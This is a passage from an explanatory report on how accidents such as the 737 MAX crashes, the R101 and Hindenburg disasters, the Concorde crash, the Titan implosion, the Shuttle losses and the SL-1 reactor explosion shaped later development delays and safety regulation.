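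Part of the delay comes from the reaction to the crashes. In its statement on the MAX 7, the FAA (2026) described almost a decade of review, in which its staff carried out or directly reviewed work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilot behaviour. The MAX 10 needed nearly 1,000 test flights, and according to Ryan it was the first airliner approved under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. When Boeing postponed the larger 777X to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge, its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, attributed the delay to the certification process and said no new technical fault had appeared (FOX 13 Seattle, *Boeing pushes 777X jet deliveries to 2027 amid certification delays*, 2025).

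But these aircraft also had engineering problems, several of which had nothing to do with MCAS. The 777X's engines ran late before its first flight, and in 2024 Boeing paused test flights after finding cracks in the parts that hold the engines to the wing. In September 2026 Ortberg announced another delay because the engines still lacked approval, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*. KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reports that a seal in the engine wore out too soon, but that GE Aerospace, the engine's maker, expected no effect on entry into service. Boeing had also missed deadlines long before the crashes. Its 787 entered service in 2011, more than three years late.

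Engineering and political causes are hard to separate in the MAX 7's delay. The aircraft's engine anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. MAXs already in service had the same flaw, and the FAA let them keep flying as long as pilots limited their use of the system. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the MAX 7 could enter service on similar terms, but withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after the door plug failure, and redesigned the system. The defect was an engineering fault, but the political climate had a lot to do with the decision that the MAX 7 had to wait for a fix while hundreds of similar aircraft flew without one.

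The accidents therefore probably explain a substantial part of the delay to the MAX 7 and MAX 10 and a smaller part of the 777X's delay. Attributing all of the delay to the 2020 Act overstates the law's effect.

### Time saved and time lost

Boeing put the enlarged MCAS into service on the original MAX without a full review. A proper review, a second sensor input and simulator training would have delayed the certificate by perhaps 6 to 12 months. This is a guess, but most of the work was on software, and Boeing already had a two-sensor version on its tanker. The US grounding lasted 20 months, so the shortcut led to a net loss of roughly 8 to 14 months there. In China the net loss was roughly 34 to 40 months, though politics and the pandemic account for some of that.

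The guess could be too low, because the repairs after the crashes took 20 months and the same work might have taken as long beforehand. In that case, Boeing neither gained nor lost time in the United States by rushing, and still lost about $20 billion. But 20 months is probably too high an estimate, because the later review also covered faults unrelated to MCAS and continued into the pandemic.

Individual aircraft did worse than these totals suggest. The MAX had been in service for 22 months when regulators grounded it worldwide. Deliveries had sped up over that period, so the average aircraft had flown for less than 11 months before standing idle for 20.

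The result changes if the shortcut is taken to be reusing the 737 at all. The FAA's ranges imply that an amended certificate takes two to four years less than a new one. By that measure, Boeing still saved 4 to 28 months in the United States, even after the grounding. But reusing the airframe did not require Boeing to rely on one sensor or keep MCAS out of the manual, so it could have avoided the crashes and still saved most of that time.

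This excludes the later models. The MAX 7 is about seven years late and the MAX 10 about six. If the crashes caused only a quarter of each delay, they delayed the MAX 7 by 21 months and the MAX 10 by 18, each longer than the assumed time saved on the original MAX.

Airlines could keep flying older 737s or buy from Airbus, so air travel as a whole lost little. Airbus pulled ahead in deliveries after the crashes, as Semafor notes. But it could not build enough aircraft for everyone, and most of Boeing's customers stayed. The MAX 10 alone had 1,555 orders when the FAA approved it. Reuters' *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026) attributes Boeing's larger-than-expected loss that autumn to supply shortages and production delays. The company had a record backlog of more than 6,300 airliners at the time.

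## Airships, Concorde, maglev trains and the Titan submersible

The Comet and the 737 MAX went back into service after their accidents, but some other machines returned only briefly or never. People often say that a single accident ended the use of airships, in the case of the Hindenburg, and of supersonic airliners, in the case of Concorde. This is hard to test because nobody can know what would have happened without the accident. It helps to look at how well the technology was doing beforehand, and at what its backers and foreign rivals did with it afterwards.

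### R101 and the British airship programme

In 1924 the British government decided to build two giant airships to carry passengers around the empire. A private company built the R100, and the Air Ministry's engineers built the R101 at Cardington in Bedfordshire. Both floated on bags of hydrogen inside a rigid metal frame. The R101 first flew in October 1929 but could not lift enough to reach India with a useful load, so the engineers cut it in two and added another gasbag, which made it 46 feet longer.

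They were working to a political deadline. Lord Thomson, the air minister, wanted to fly to India and back while the empire's prime ministers were meeting in London in October 1930. The Press Association's *Loss of the R101* reproduces a minute in which he accepted a delay for the alterations as long as the airship was ready by the last week of September. He insisted on keeping to the programme because he had made his plans around it. Officials denied undue haste, and other ministry minutes record Thomson telling the head of the programme that there was to be no rush on his account.

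The rebuilt R101 made one trial flight, on 1 October. An oil cooler failed, so the crew never ran the full-speed test. The director of civil aviation, Sir Sefton Brancker, issued a certificate of airworthiness the next day, and the airship left for India on the evening of 4 October. Early the next morning it came down in a storm near Beauvais in northern France and burned. The crash killed 48 of the 54 people on board, including Brancker and Thomson.

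Frederick McWade, the government's inspector at Cardington, had already found holes in the gasbags where they rubbed against the frame, and he refused to recommend a further permit to fly while the problem remained. The engineers padded the frame. According to the Hokitika Guardian's *R101 Enquiry* (1930), McWade testified that the padding was satisfactory but that the bags still rubbed. When Sir John Simon, who led the inquiry, asked whether he would have granted the certificate, McWade said he was afraid he would not.

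The inquiry concluded that the storm tore the fabric and the front bags lost gas, as the Press Association's *Damaged in Storm* reported. This explanation leaked to a newspaper before publication. Simon's court also concluded that the airship would not have left that evening if reasons of public policy had not made the trip seem so desirable. The R101 is therefore a much clearer case of hurried approval than the Comet. Its certificate covered a design that had barely flown since the airship was rebuilt. A few weeks of trials in rough weather might have exposed the weakness, but they might also have destroyed the airship over England.

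Britain kept its airship programme for ten months after the crash. After the inquiry reported, the prime minister told Parliament that airships had "neither proved a failure nor achieved an assured success" (Hansard, *Statement by the Prime Minister*). The cabinet abandoned the programme in August 1931, when the Depression was forcing it to look for savings. The R100 was scrapped, although it had flown to Canada and back in the summer of 1930. Even before the crash, the programme's engineers had realised that neither airship would pay its way on the planned routes and had started designing a larger one. The crash made the programme an easy target for cuts, so it probably hastened an end that money troubles would have brought within a few years.

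### The Hindenburg and the aeroplane

Germany's passenger airships were doing much better. The Graf Zeppelin had flown about a million miles since 1928 without killing a passenger, and the larger Hindenburg made 17 round trips across the Atlantic in 1936. On 6 May 1937 the Hindenburg caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey. The fire killed 35 of the 97 people on board and one man on the ground. The Graf Zeppelin was flying home from Brazil at the time, and it never carried paying passengers after that flight.

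The fire stopped the service, but it is less clear why the service never restarted, because helium was an obvious remedy. Helium lifts almost as well as hydrogen and does not burn, but the United States produced nearly all of it and had restricted exports since the 1920s. A few months after the fire, Congress loosened the law so that foreign commercial airships could use American helium, a rare example of an accident leading a government to relax a restriction. The Zeppelin company adapted its next airship to helium, which meant carrying about 40 passengers instead of the Hindenburg's 72.

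After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the US interior secretary, Harold Ickes, refused to release the helium because he feared Germany would use it militarily. The new airship flew on hydrogen, without paying passengers, until August 1939. The German government scrapped it in 1940.

Helium would have solved only the fire problem. The US Navy filled its large rigid airships with helium and still lost three of them in bad weather between 1925 and 1935. The loss of the Akron alone killed 73 people, twice as many as the Hindenburg disaster. Aeroplanes were also beginning to compete with airships. Pan American's flying boats began carrying passengers across the Pacific in 1936 and across the Atlantic in June 1939. They crossed the Atlantic in about a day, while the Hindenburg took two or three.

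The Hindenburg fire therefore ended passenger airships abruptly, but aeroplanes and the war would have ended them within a few years anyway. The lasting rule, found in American design criteria for airships, is only that the lifting gas must not burn. Such a gas provides somewhat less lift and costs a little more, but designers can still build airships with it.

### Concorde

Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, had carried passengers since January 1976 without a fatal accident. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another airliner. The strip cut a tyre, and a heavy piece of rubber struck the underside of the wing. The blow sent a pressure wave through the fuel and burst the tank. The leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed into a hotel, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

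Concorde was not rushed into service. Britain and France agreed to build it in 1962, and it entered service 13 years later after an unusually long programme of test flights. But burst tyres were a known problem. French investigators counted 57 earlier tyre failures, six of which had led to a punctured fuel tank. Airlines and regulators made some changes after a serious incident in 1979 and then let the aircraft keep flying. The weak point was therefore how they responded to years of tyre failures in service, which initial certification could not have revealed.

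Air France stopped its Concorde flights at once. British Airways continued for three weeks, until regulators said they were about to suspend the aircraft's certificate. Engineers then lined the fuel tanks with Kevlar, a very strong fibre. They also protected some of the wiring and fitted tyres less likely to throw off large pieces. British Airways spent about £17 million modifying its seven aircraft. Passenger flights resumed on 7 November 2001, more than 15 months after Air France had stopped them.

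Concorde flew for less than two more years. In April 2003 both airlines announced that they would retire it, blaming weak demand and rising maintenance costs. Air France stopped at the end of May and British Airways on 24 October. Demand for expensive transatlantic travel had slumped when the technology boom ended, and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airbus, which had inherited responsibility for supporting the design, wanted the airlines to pay for a costly programme of further maintenance. That cost could be spread over only 12 aircraft, so a fault that would be a modest expense for a fleet of thousands, like the 737's, could be enough to end the service.

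The crash probably contributed to Concorde's retirement by using up money and giving regular customers more than a year to find other ways to travel. Without it, Concorde might have flown for several more years. It would probably still have had no successor, because supersonic airliners had failed commercially long before. Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, and later that year the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and production ended in 1979.

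No accident prompted the noise ban, but it has restricted supersonic travel far more than any rule that followed the Concorde crash. It had stood for more than half a century when the president ordered the FAA to repeal it in June 2025.

### The Transrapid maglev train

Magnets hold a maglev train just clear of its track and push it along. Germany's version, the Transrapid, ran on a test track in the Emsland region, near the Dutch border. On 22 September 2006, a train there hit a maintenance vehicle at about 170 kilometres an hour, killing 23 people. The controllers had let the train leave while the vehicle was still on the track, and the automatic safety system did not cover maintenance vehicles. The collision was unrelated to levitation and could have happened on any railway with the same gap in its controls.

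Eighteen months after the crash, the German government cancelled the country's only planned commercial line, from Munich's main station to its airport. The events in between suggest that the reason was cost rather than the crash. In September 2007, a year after the crash, the federal and Bavarian governments agreed on funding for the line at an estimated cost of €1.85 billion. They cancelled it in March 2008, when the estimate rose to more than €3 billion. Germany had also abandoned an earlier planned Transrapid line, between Berlin and Hamburg, because of its cost in 2000, six years before the crash.

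Shanghai's airport maglev line, which uses the German technology, had been carrying passengers since 2004 and kept running after the crash. In 2021, a Chinese state manufacturer unveiled a maglev train designed for 600 kilometres an hour. Japan uses a different system with superconducting magnets, and one of its trains reached 603 kilometres an hour in 2015. A Japanese line from Tokyo to Nagoya is under construction, but its opening has been delayed to the mid-2030s.

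The accident did not end maglev, and as far as the evidence shows, it did not hasten maglev's end in Germany. Competition from ordinary high-speed trains was a bigger obstacle than fear of another crash, because they could already do most of the same work on tracks that connected to the existing network.

### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company, built the Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Most deep-diving submersibles have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. The Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end, which left room for five people.

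Owners of submersibles can have them checked by a classification society, a private organisation that compares a vessel's design and construction with published rules and then keeps inspecting it. OceanGate discussed this with one society from 2016 but never obtained a certificate. In February 2019 the company defended going without one in a blog post, which the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* quotes. OceanGate argued that approval of new ideas often took several years because no standards existed for them, and that educating outsiders about each innovation before real-world testing was "an anathema to rapid innovation". Later that year Bahamian officials said the Titan would need classification to operate in their waters. OceanGate did not pursue its application to register there.

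OceanGate's complaint that classification would cause delay was reasonable, since a classification society would have had to work out how to judge a carbon-fibre hull. But the lack of standards also meant that nobody knew how such a hull would age. OceanGate found damage in its first cylinder in 2019 and had to build another. It never checked whether the new cylinder was as strong as the design calculations assumed. Instead it relied on sensors that recorded strain in the hull and the sound of breaking fibres, but it had not shown that they would warn the crew in time to surface.

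The second hull reached the depth of the Titanic 13 times in 2021 and 2022. On 15 July 2022 the people inside heard a loud bang as they surfaced. OceanGate made three more deep dives that month. The U.S. Coast Guard faulted the company for not acting on that season's sensor data and for storing the Titan badly over the winter (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). On 18 June 2023, on its first deep dive of the season, the hull imploded and killed all five people on board, including OceanGate's chief executive.

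Like the Comet's cabin, the Titan's hull probably failed because each pressure cycle added to the damage. But the Comet had passed its regulator's tests, whereas OceanGate knowingly went without independent checks. Classification would probably have required tests of the finished material, and those tests had a good chance of finding the weakness.

Governments also missed chances to intervene. The regulator Transport Canada knew that the Titan was sailing from St John's but treated it as cargo on its support ship. The regulator's 2005 policy required classification for passenger submersibles on domestic voyages, but few of its staff knew about it. In the United States, the Titan avoided stricter inspection because the Coast Guard did not treat it as a passenger vessel for hire, as the trade magazine The Maritime Executive explains.

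OceanGate halted all its operations after the implosion, according to *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025). The accident has probably also put customers and insurers off carbon-fibre hulls for deep dives, but it did not stop the use of submersibles in general. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that others had dived in Canadian waters both before and after the accident, and that three submersible companies in British Columbia had each been in business for more than 40 years. Their customers had no reason to think that a steel or titanium sphere shared the Titan's fault.

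### Three years of recommendations

The Titan implosion led to many proposals but few rules. In August 2025 the Coast Guard's investigators called the deaths preventable and made 17 recommendations, including wider federal requirements for submersibles on scientific or commercial dives. The head of the Coast Guard then had to decide which to accept. As of July 2026, the Coast Guard's public page on the case, *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation*, listed no final decision, although one may exist elsewhere. The National Transportation Safety Board, the main US accident investigator, also found American rules inadequate and made four more recommendations to the Coast Guard in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025).

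Canada has done slightly more. In April 2026, Transport Canada issued a bulletin, *Requirements for passenger submersibles operating in Canadian waters* (2026), telling operators to give the authorities 96 hours' notice of a dive, with details of the vessel's certificates and an emergency plan. The bulletin otherwise mostly restates existing standards. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada welcomed it but pointed out that such bulletins are not enforceable. In June 2026 the board recommended making the international guidelines for passenger submersibles compulsory for anyone diving in Canadian waters or from a Canadian ship. Those guidelines date from 2001 and bind operators only in countries that have written them into law.

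Three years after the implosion, safety rules had hardly tightened. This may be because very few people travel in deep-diving submersibles, and the Titan's passengers had chosen an expedition that most of the public would never consider. By contrast, the sinking of the Titanic in 1912 killed about 1,500 people on an ordinary passenger route, and governments adopted the first international convention on safety at sea less than two years later.

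## Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia

NASA, the US space agency, lost three crews between 1967 and 2003, and each time it stopped flying astronauts for a long period before resuming. No outside regulator had approved the spacecraft. NASA set its own safety requirements, and its own managers judged whether a spacecraft met them.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their capsule on a Florida launch pad when fire broke out in the cabin and killed all three. They were due to make the first crewed Apollo flight on 21 February. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* gives an electrical arc as the most probable cause, though investigators never identified its exact source.

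The fire spread so quickly because NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure outside. This gave the cabin more than five times as much oxygen as ordinary air. The cabin also held a lot of flammable material. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter of NASA history, recounts that a medical researcher, Emanuel Roth, had warned the agency in 1964 that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in pure oxygen. But NASA officials believed they had removed every source of ignition, and the earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules had used pure oxygen without a fire.

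The programme was trying to reach the Moon by the end of 1969. The board did not list schedule pressure among its findings, but it described a spacecraft that had left the factory unfinished. When the capsule was delivered, 113 significant engineering changes were still outstanding, and engineers issued 623 more orders afterwards. Some of the equipment on board was uncertified. Staff received 209 pages of revised test instructions the evening before the test, though the board did not think the late instructions caused the fire. They began the test without completing or signing the list of conditions that had to be met first.

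During the stand-down, engineers replaced much of the flammable material, protected the wiring and plumbing, and fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds. They also changed the cabin atmosphere on the launch pad to 60 per cent oxygen and 40 per cent nitrogen, and the crew switched gradually to low-pressure pure oxygen in flight. NASA had hesitated over mixing gases because nitrogen can give astronauts the bends if the cabin suddenly loses pressure. The board also called for a clearer division of responsibilities between NASA's centres and the manufacturer, and for emergency crews to train regularly.

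### Why Apollo still met its deadline

Astronauts flew again on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon nine months later, on 20 July 1969. The fire delayed the programme by less than the 20-month gap in crewed flights, mainly because NASA stopped only those flights.

In November 1967 NASA launched the first Saturn V, the rocket built for the Moon flights, and all three stages worked. In January 1968 it tested the lunar module, the landing craft, without a crew. A second Saturn V shook violently and lost two engines on its April flight, so engineers could fix those faults before anyone rode on the rocket.

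The lunar module was also late for unrelated reasons and did not carry astronauts until March 1969, so NASA probably could not have landed on the Moon much earlier even without the fire. The capsule that burned was an early model that could not dock with the lunar module, and a more capable version was already in development. Engineers put the safety changes into the later version, and NASA never flew a crew in the earlier one.

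The investigation was quick because NASA gave it so many people. *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history, reports that 1,500 people directly supported it, 900 of them from industry and universities. The board briefed senior officials on early recommendations within a month of the fire, so redesign could begin before the final report.

NASA then took a large risk to save time, sending three astronauts around the Moon in December 1968 on only the third Saturn V ever launched. Apollo is a good example of a programme recovering from an accident, but it had a national deadline, generous funding and plenty of other work to do in the meantime, a combination few commercial developers would have.

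### Challenger and the commercial satellites

The Space Shuttle first flew in 1981. NASA meant it to be a reusable spacecraft that would launch almost everything the United States sent into orbit. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The fault was in a joint between two sections of one of Challenger's solid-fuel boosters. Rubber rings sealed the joint, but pressure at ignition bent it slightly open, and the rings had to spring outwards to close the gap. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and the weather that morning was far colder than at any previous launch. Hot gas leaked through the joint and reached the main fuel tank. The night before, engineers at the booster's manufacturer had advised against launching, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected.

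The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had set a schedule without providing the resources to meet it. An early plan had called for a flight every week. In 1985 the target was 24 flights a year by 1990, but that year's nine flights had already strained the system. Congress and the White House had added to the pressure by expecting reliable launches at internationally competitive prices.

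In the Challenger accident, haste in operating the Shuttle mattered more than haste in designing it. NASA had seen hot gas damage the booster seals on earlier flights, and in 1985 the manufacturer started work on a stronger joint. The Shuttle kept flying during that work, much as the FAA later let the 737 MAX fly while Boeing rewrote its software.

Flights resumed on 29 September 1988, after 32 months. The new joint had a metal lip to stop it from opening, a third rubber ring and heaters. NASA also created a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency.

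The longest-lasting change was to what the Shuttle carried. In August 1986 President Reagan announced that it would stop launching ordinary commercial satellites, which did not need astronauts. The armed forces also moved most of their satellites to uncrewed rockets, though the Air Force had already ordered some of these rockets in 1985 to avoid depending on the Shuttle. The Shuttle never again flew more than eight times in a year. The restriction hurt the Shuttle but helped American rocket makers, which no longer had to compete with a subsidised government vehicle. Europe's Ariane rocket also gained customers.

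### Columbia and the end of the Shuttle

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the Shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the hole and destroyed the wing, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives equal weight to the physical and organisational causes of the accident. Foam had come off on almost all flights, and NASA did not fully understand why, according to the board's *Findings*. Managers had come to treat the foam loss as a repair job rather than a danger.

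The evidence of schedule pressure is more direct for Columbia than for Apollo 1. NASA had promised to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this deadline an artificial requirement that put intense pressure on the schedule. In October 2002 a large piece of foam had struck another Shuttle's booster, and the Board concluded that the Node 2 deadline encouraged managers to keep flying. During Columbia's flight, engineers worried about the wing asked for photographs of it, but managers did not pursue them.

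Graham Warwick reported for Flightglobal that the board made 29 recommendations, 15 of them to be completed before the next flight. NASA removed the foam ramp that had broken off and installed heaters in its place. Astronauts began inspecting the Shuttle's heat shield in orbit with cameras and lasers on a long boom, and the space station's crew photographed its underside before it docked. NASA also planned for a stranded crew to wait on the station until another Shuttle could fetch them, and set up an independent engineering centre to examine technical problems.

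The next Shuttle flew on 26 July 2005, just under 30 months after the Columbia accident. It shed another large piece of foam, which showed that part of the original problem remained unsolved. NASA waited almost a year before launching another Shuttle.

In January 2004 President George W. Bush decided to retire the Shuttle once the space station was complete, which he expected in 2010. The board had urged NASA to recertify the whole vehicle if it flew beyond that year. The last flight took place in July 2011, and the United States could not launch its own astronauts again until May 2020. In the meantime, Russia's Soyuz capsules carried them, as they had during the stand-down.

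The accident probably brought the Shuttle's retirement forward, but the Shuttle was also old and very expensive, and only three orbiters were left. The nearly nine-year gap that followed was due at least as much to the cancellation of one replacement programme and tight funding for the next as to the accident.

### Falcon 9 and shorter pauses

Uncrewed commercial rockets can return to flight much faster. On 28 June 2015 a Falcon 9, built by the private company SpaceX, broke up while carrying supplies to the space station. A strut had failed and released a helium bottle inside a fuel tank. Falcon 9 flights resumed on 21 December, less than six months later. On 1 September 2016 another Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad during fuelling, destroying a communications satellite, after oxygen became trapped in the wrapping of a helium tank. Flights resumed after four and a half months. In July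 2024 an upper stage failed with SpaceX's own satellites on board, and Falcon 9 flew again after 15 days.

Other failures help to show which differences matter.

| Failure | Deaths | Operator | Months until next comparable flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, 1967 | 3 | NASA | 20 |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | 1 | Soviet government | 18 |
| Soyuz 11, 1971 | 3 | Soviet government | 27 |
| Challenger, 1986 | 7 | NASA | 32 |
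| Titan 34D rocket, 1986 | 0 | US Air Force | 18 |
| Columbia, 2003 | 7 | NASA | 30 |
| SpaceShipTwo, 2014 | 1 | Private | 41 |
| Falcon 9, 2015 | 0 | Private | 6 |
| Falcon 9, 2016 | 0 | Private | 4.5 |
| Soyuz MS-10, 2018 | 0 | Russian government | 2 |

Deaths seem to affect the length of a pause most. Every pause after a fatal accident lasted at least 18 months, in both the Soviet Union and the United States. When a Soyuz carrying two people failed in 2018, its escape system saved them, and crews were flying again within two months. The exception is the Titan 34D, which had a long pause even though nobody was aboard. It had failed twice in a row while carrying costly spy satellites, and the Air Force was reluctant to risk another soon.

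The number of vehicles also affects how soon flights can resume. NASA had four Shuttles in 1986 and again in 2003, so each accident destroyed a quarter of the fleet. SpaceX was building a new Falcon 9 for every flight in 2015 and 2016, so the next one was already being built. Virgin Galactic had only one SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane for tourists, and it broke up on a test flight in 2014. The company had to finish a second one before its next powered flight, 41 months later.

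That case also suggests that private ownership does not guarantee a quick return to flight. SpaceX had a strong reason to hurry because it earned money by launching and its customers could go elsewhere, whereas Congress funded the Shuttle even while it was grounded. But Virgin Galactic needed revenue as badly as SpaceX did, and it did not return quickly.

The form of government oversight probably helped SpaceX. The company led its own investigations under the supervision of the FAA, which licenses commercial launches. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) explains that the agency's job is to protect the public and that, unlike with airliners, it has no authority over the design of launch vehicles. SpaceX therefore had to satisfy the FAA that another failure would not endanger people on the ground, while its customers decided whether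 to trust the rocket with their satellites. NASA was stricter about its astronauts, and after the 2016 explosion it required seven flights of an improved Falcon 9 before it would put a crew on one.

### The moratorium on passenger safety rules

The same division applies to private passengers. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* explains that the agency licenses the launch and checks that the vehicle works in a test flight before passengers board, but does not certify the vehicle as safe for them. The company must tell each passenger this in writing, describe the risks and obtain their consent. The FAA does require life support, smoke detection and fire suppression.

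In 2004, Congress barred the FAA from going much further, so that companies could try different designs before rules restricted them. This moratorium, also called the learning period, was meant to last eight years. The amendments listed in the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* show that Congress has extended it eight times, most recently in December 2024, and it now ends on 1 January 2028. When the Congressional Research Service updated *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) on 17 November 2026, that date still stood, and Congress had not yet decided whether to extend the moratorium again.

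A fatal accident would not by itself end the moratorium early. Even now, the FAA may restrict or ban a design feature or practice that has caused a serious or fatal injury on a licensed flight, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of one. But Congress would have to change the law before the agency could write general rules for passenger safety.

Political pressure could make Congress do so quickly. RAND, a research organisation that studied the question for the government, recommended in 2023 that the moratorium lapse, partly to avoid a rush to regulate after a high-profile accident. SpaceNews reports that RAND wanted the FAA and industry to develop rules gradually. Companies reply that rules written too early would also do harm. A SpaceX executive warned that such rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage", and in April 2025 an industry committee advising the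 FAA saw no urgent need for a new framework. But RAND found no sign that the moratorium had helped companies agree on voluntary standards, which was one of the hopes for it.

The only test so far is evidence against a rapid backlash. After SpaceShipTwo's co-pilot died in 2014, the FAA could have used its exception to issue new rules but did not, and the accident investigators did not recommend any. He was a professional test pilot, and the death of several paying passengers might bring a stronger reaction. Paying customers died on the Titan submersible, though, and American rules have hardly changed since. Space tourism is a similarly small industry. By May 2025 there had been 51 licensed or permitted commercial flights with people on board, too few to establish how safe the industry is.

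Rules to protect the public are changing separately. Since March 2026, launch companies have had to use a newer type of licence. The FAA says a single licence can cover many flights, vehicle configurations and launch sites. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports further proposals on aborting flights and on the risks of re-entry, and a wider overhaul of licensing planned for 2027.

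Passenger rules will take longer. In 2024 the FAA estimated that they could take effect around April 2028 if the moratorium ended at the start of 2025. A similar interval after the moratorium's current end date would put them in 2031. If passengers died before then, Congress could lift the moratorium within weeks, but the FAA would have no finished rules to replace it.

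## The SL-1 explosion and the US Army's small reactors

In the 1950s the US Army wanted small reactors for remote bases, where diesel fuel had to be delivered by ship, aircraft or sledge. One of the first, Stationary Low-Power Reactor Number One (SL-1), exploded in Idaho on 3 January 1961 and killed the three men on duty. It belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety until 1975. Like NASA, the commission was therefore responsible for checking the safety of its own equipment.

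### A power station for the Arctic

Argonne National Laboratory designed SL-1 to supply radar stations in the far north. It produced 3 megawatts of heat, enough for about 300 kilowatts of electricity and 400 of heating. Combustion Engineering, a private company, took over its operation in February 1959, and military crews worked the shifts. According to Combustion Engineering's *SL-1 Reactor Accident on January 3, 1961* (1961), the company's approved budget did not cover enough staff to supervise every shift.

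When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators lower them into the core to slow this chain reaction and raise them to speed it up. A reactor is critical when each generation of neutrons is as large as the last, which keeps its power steady. Engineers call the distance from that point reactivity and express it as a percentage. At 2 per cent above critical, each generation is about 2 per cent larger than the one before.

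Operators can control a critical reactor because about 0.7 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, seconds or even a minute after the atom splits. While the chain reaction depends on those late neutrons, power changes slowly. A reactor reaches prompt criticality when the immediate neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. Beyond that point, power can multiply within milliseconds, too fast for any operator or motor to respond.

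SL-1 had only five control rods, and raising the central one, rod 9, could start the reactor even with the other four fully inserted. Combustion Engineering estimated that the core would become critical with rod 9 at 17.3 inches and prompt critical 2.2 inches higher, at 19.5 inches.

### Boron strips and sticking rods

New fuel is more reactive than a reactor needs, so Argonne had fixed thin strips of aluminium and boron to it. Boron absorbs neutrons, and it was supposed to burn away gradually as the fuel did. But the strips bowed and corroded. By August 1960 operators had trouble pulling fuel out for inspection, and several strips from the centre of the core had almost completely disintegrated.

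The loss of boron reduced the shutdown margin, which is how far below critical the reactor sits with every rod inserted. Combustion Engineering estimated that the margin had fallen from 3.4 to 2.1 per cent. Operators put strips of cadmium, another neutron absorber, into two empty slots, which raised the margin to 2.9 per cent, and kept running the reactor.

The rods also stuck in about 2.5 per cent of drops during the first 22 months, and in 13 per cent between 18 November and the shutdown on 23 December 1960. Combustion Engineering mainly blamed the rod drive mechanisms. It was already developing a replacement that could be connected without raising the rod.

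The company found no evidence that these problems directly contributed to the accident. Its own figures support that finding for the boron, because restoring the original margin would have made the core only half a percentage point less reactive, and the accident exceeded prompt criticality by much more than that. The finding is harder to accept for the old drives, because they required somebody to lift the rod by hand.

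### The explosion

On the evening of 3 January, the crew was reconnecting the rods to their drives after maintenance. They had to lift each rod 4 to 6 inches to fit a nut and washer. At 9:01 p.m., rod 9 rose to about 20 inches.

General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962), the official reconstruction, estimated that the core was about 2.4 per cent above critical. Of this, 0.7 per cent depended on delayed neutrons, so the number of neutrons grew by about 1.7 per cent per generation without them. Each generation lasted less than a tenth of a millisecond, so power grew 2.7-fold every four milliseconds. It peaked at about 19 gigawatts, over 6,000 times the reactor's normal output.

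The surge was so short that it released only about as much nuclear energy as SL-1 normally produced in 43 seconds, but it heated the middle of the core fast enough to vaporise some of the fuel plates. Steam then drove seven feet of water upwards into the lid at about 160 feet per second. The impact raised the pressure to about 10,000 pounds per square inch, threw heavy plugs out of the lid and lifted the vessel nine feet. Two of the men died at once and the third soon after rescuers carried him out, according to the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2022).

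The safety systems could do nothing, because the other four rods were already fully inserted. The backup was a hand-operated pump that injected boric acid at about 25 gallons an hour.

### What nobody knows about the rod

The evidence for the rod's position is strong. Investigators found rod 9 jammed in its sheath at 20 inches, with no sign that it had moved after jamming. Chemical tests ruled out explosives, and General Electric rejected a hydrogen explosion as the trigger. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*, investigators built a mock-up and had men of different strengths lift a rod of the same weight. The men could raise it fast enough to cause the explosion without using their full strength. General Electric concluded that somebody had lifted the rod by hand, but conceded that "positive proof is lacking".

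Nobody knows why he lifted it at least 14 inches further than the job required. One theory is that the rod stuck and then came free suddenly as he pulled. Rods had stuck recently, which makes this plausible, but rod 9 had the best record of the five. It had dropped successfully 130 times in six months, with one brief hesitation. The drives, which Combustion Engineering considered the main cause of sticking, were also still disassembled. Rumours of suicide or a personal quarrel have circulated for decades, but the physical evidence cannot establish a motive. Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?* draws on interviews with people who were involved but describes its own account as conjecture.

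A reactor is unsafe if one person can make it explode by lifting a single rod too far, whether that person slips, misjudges the pull or does it deliberately.

### The one-stuck-rod rule

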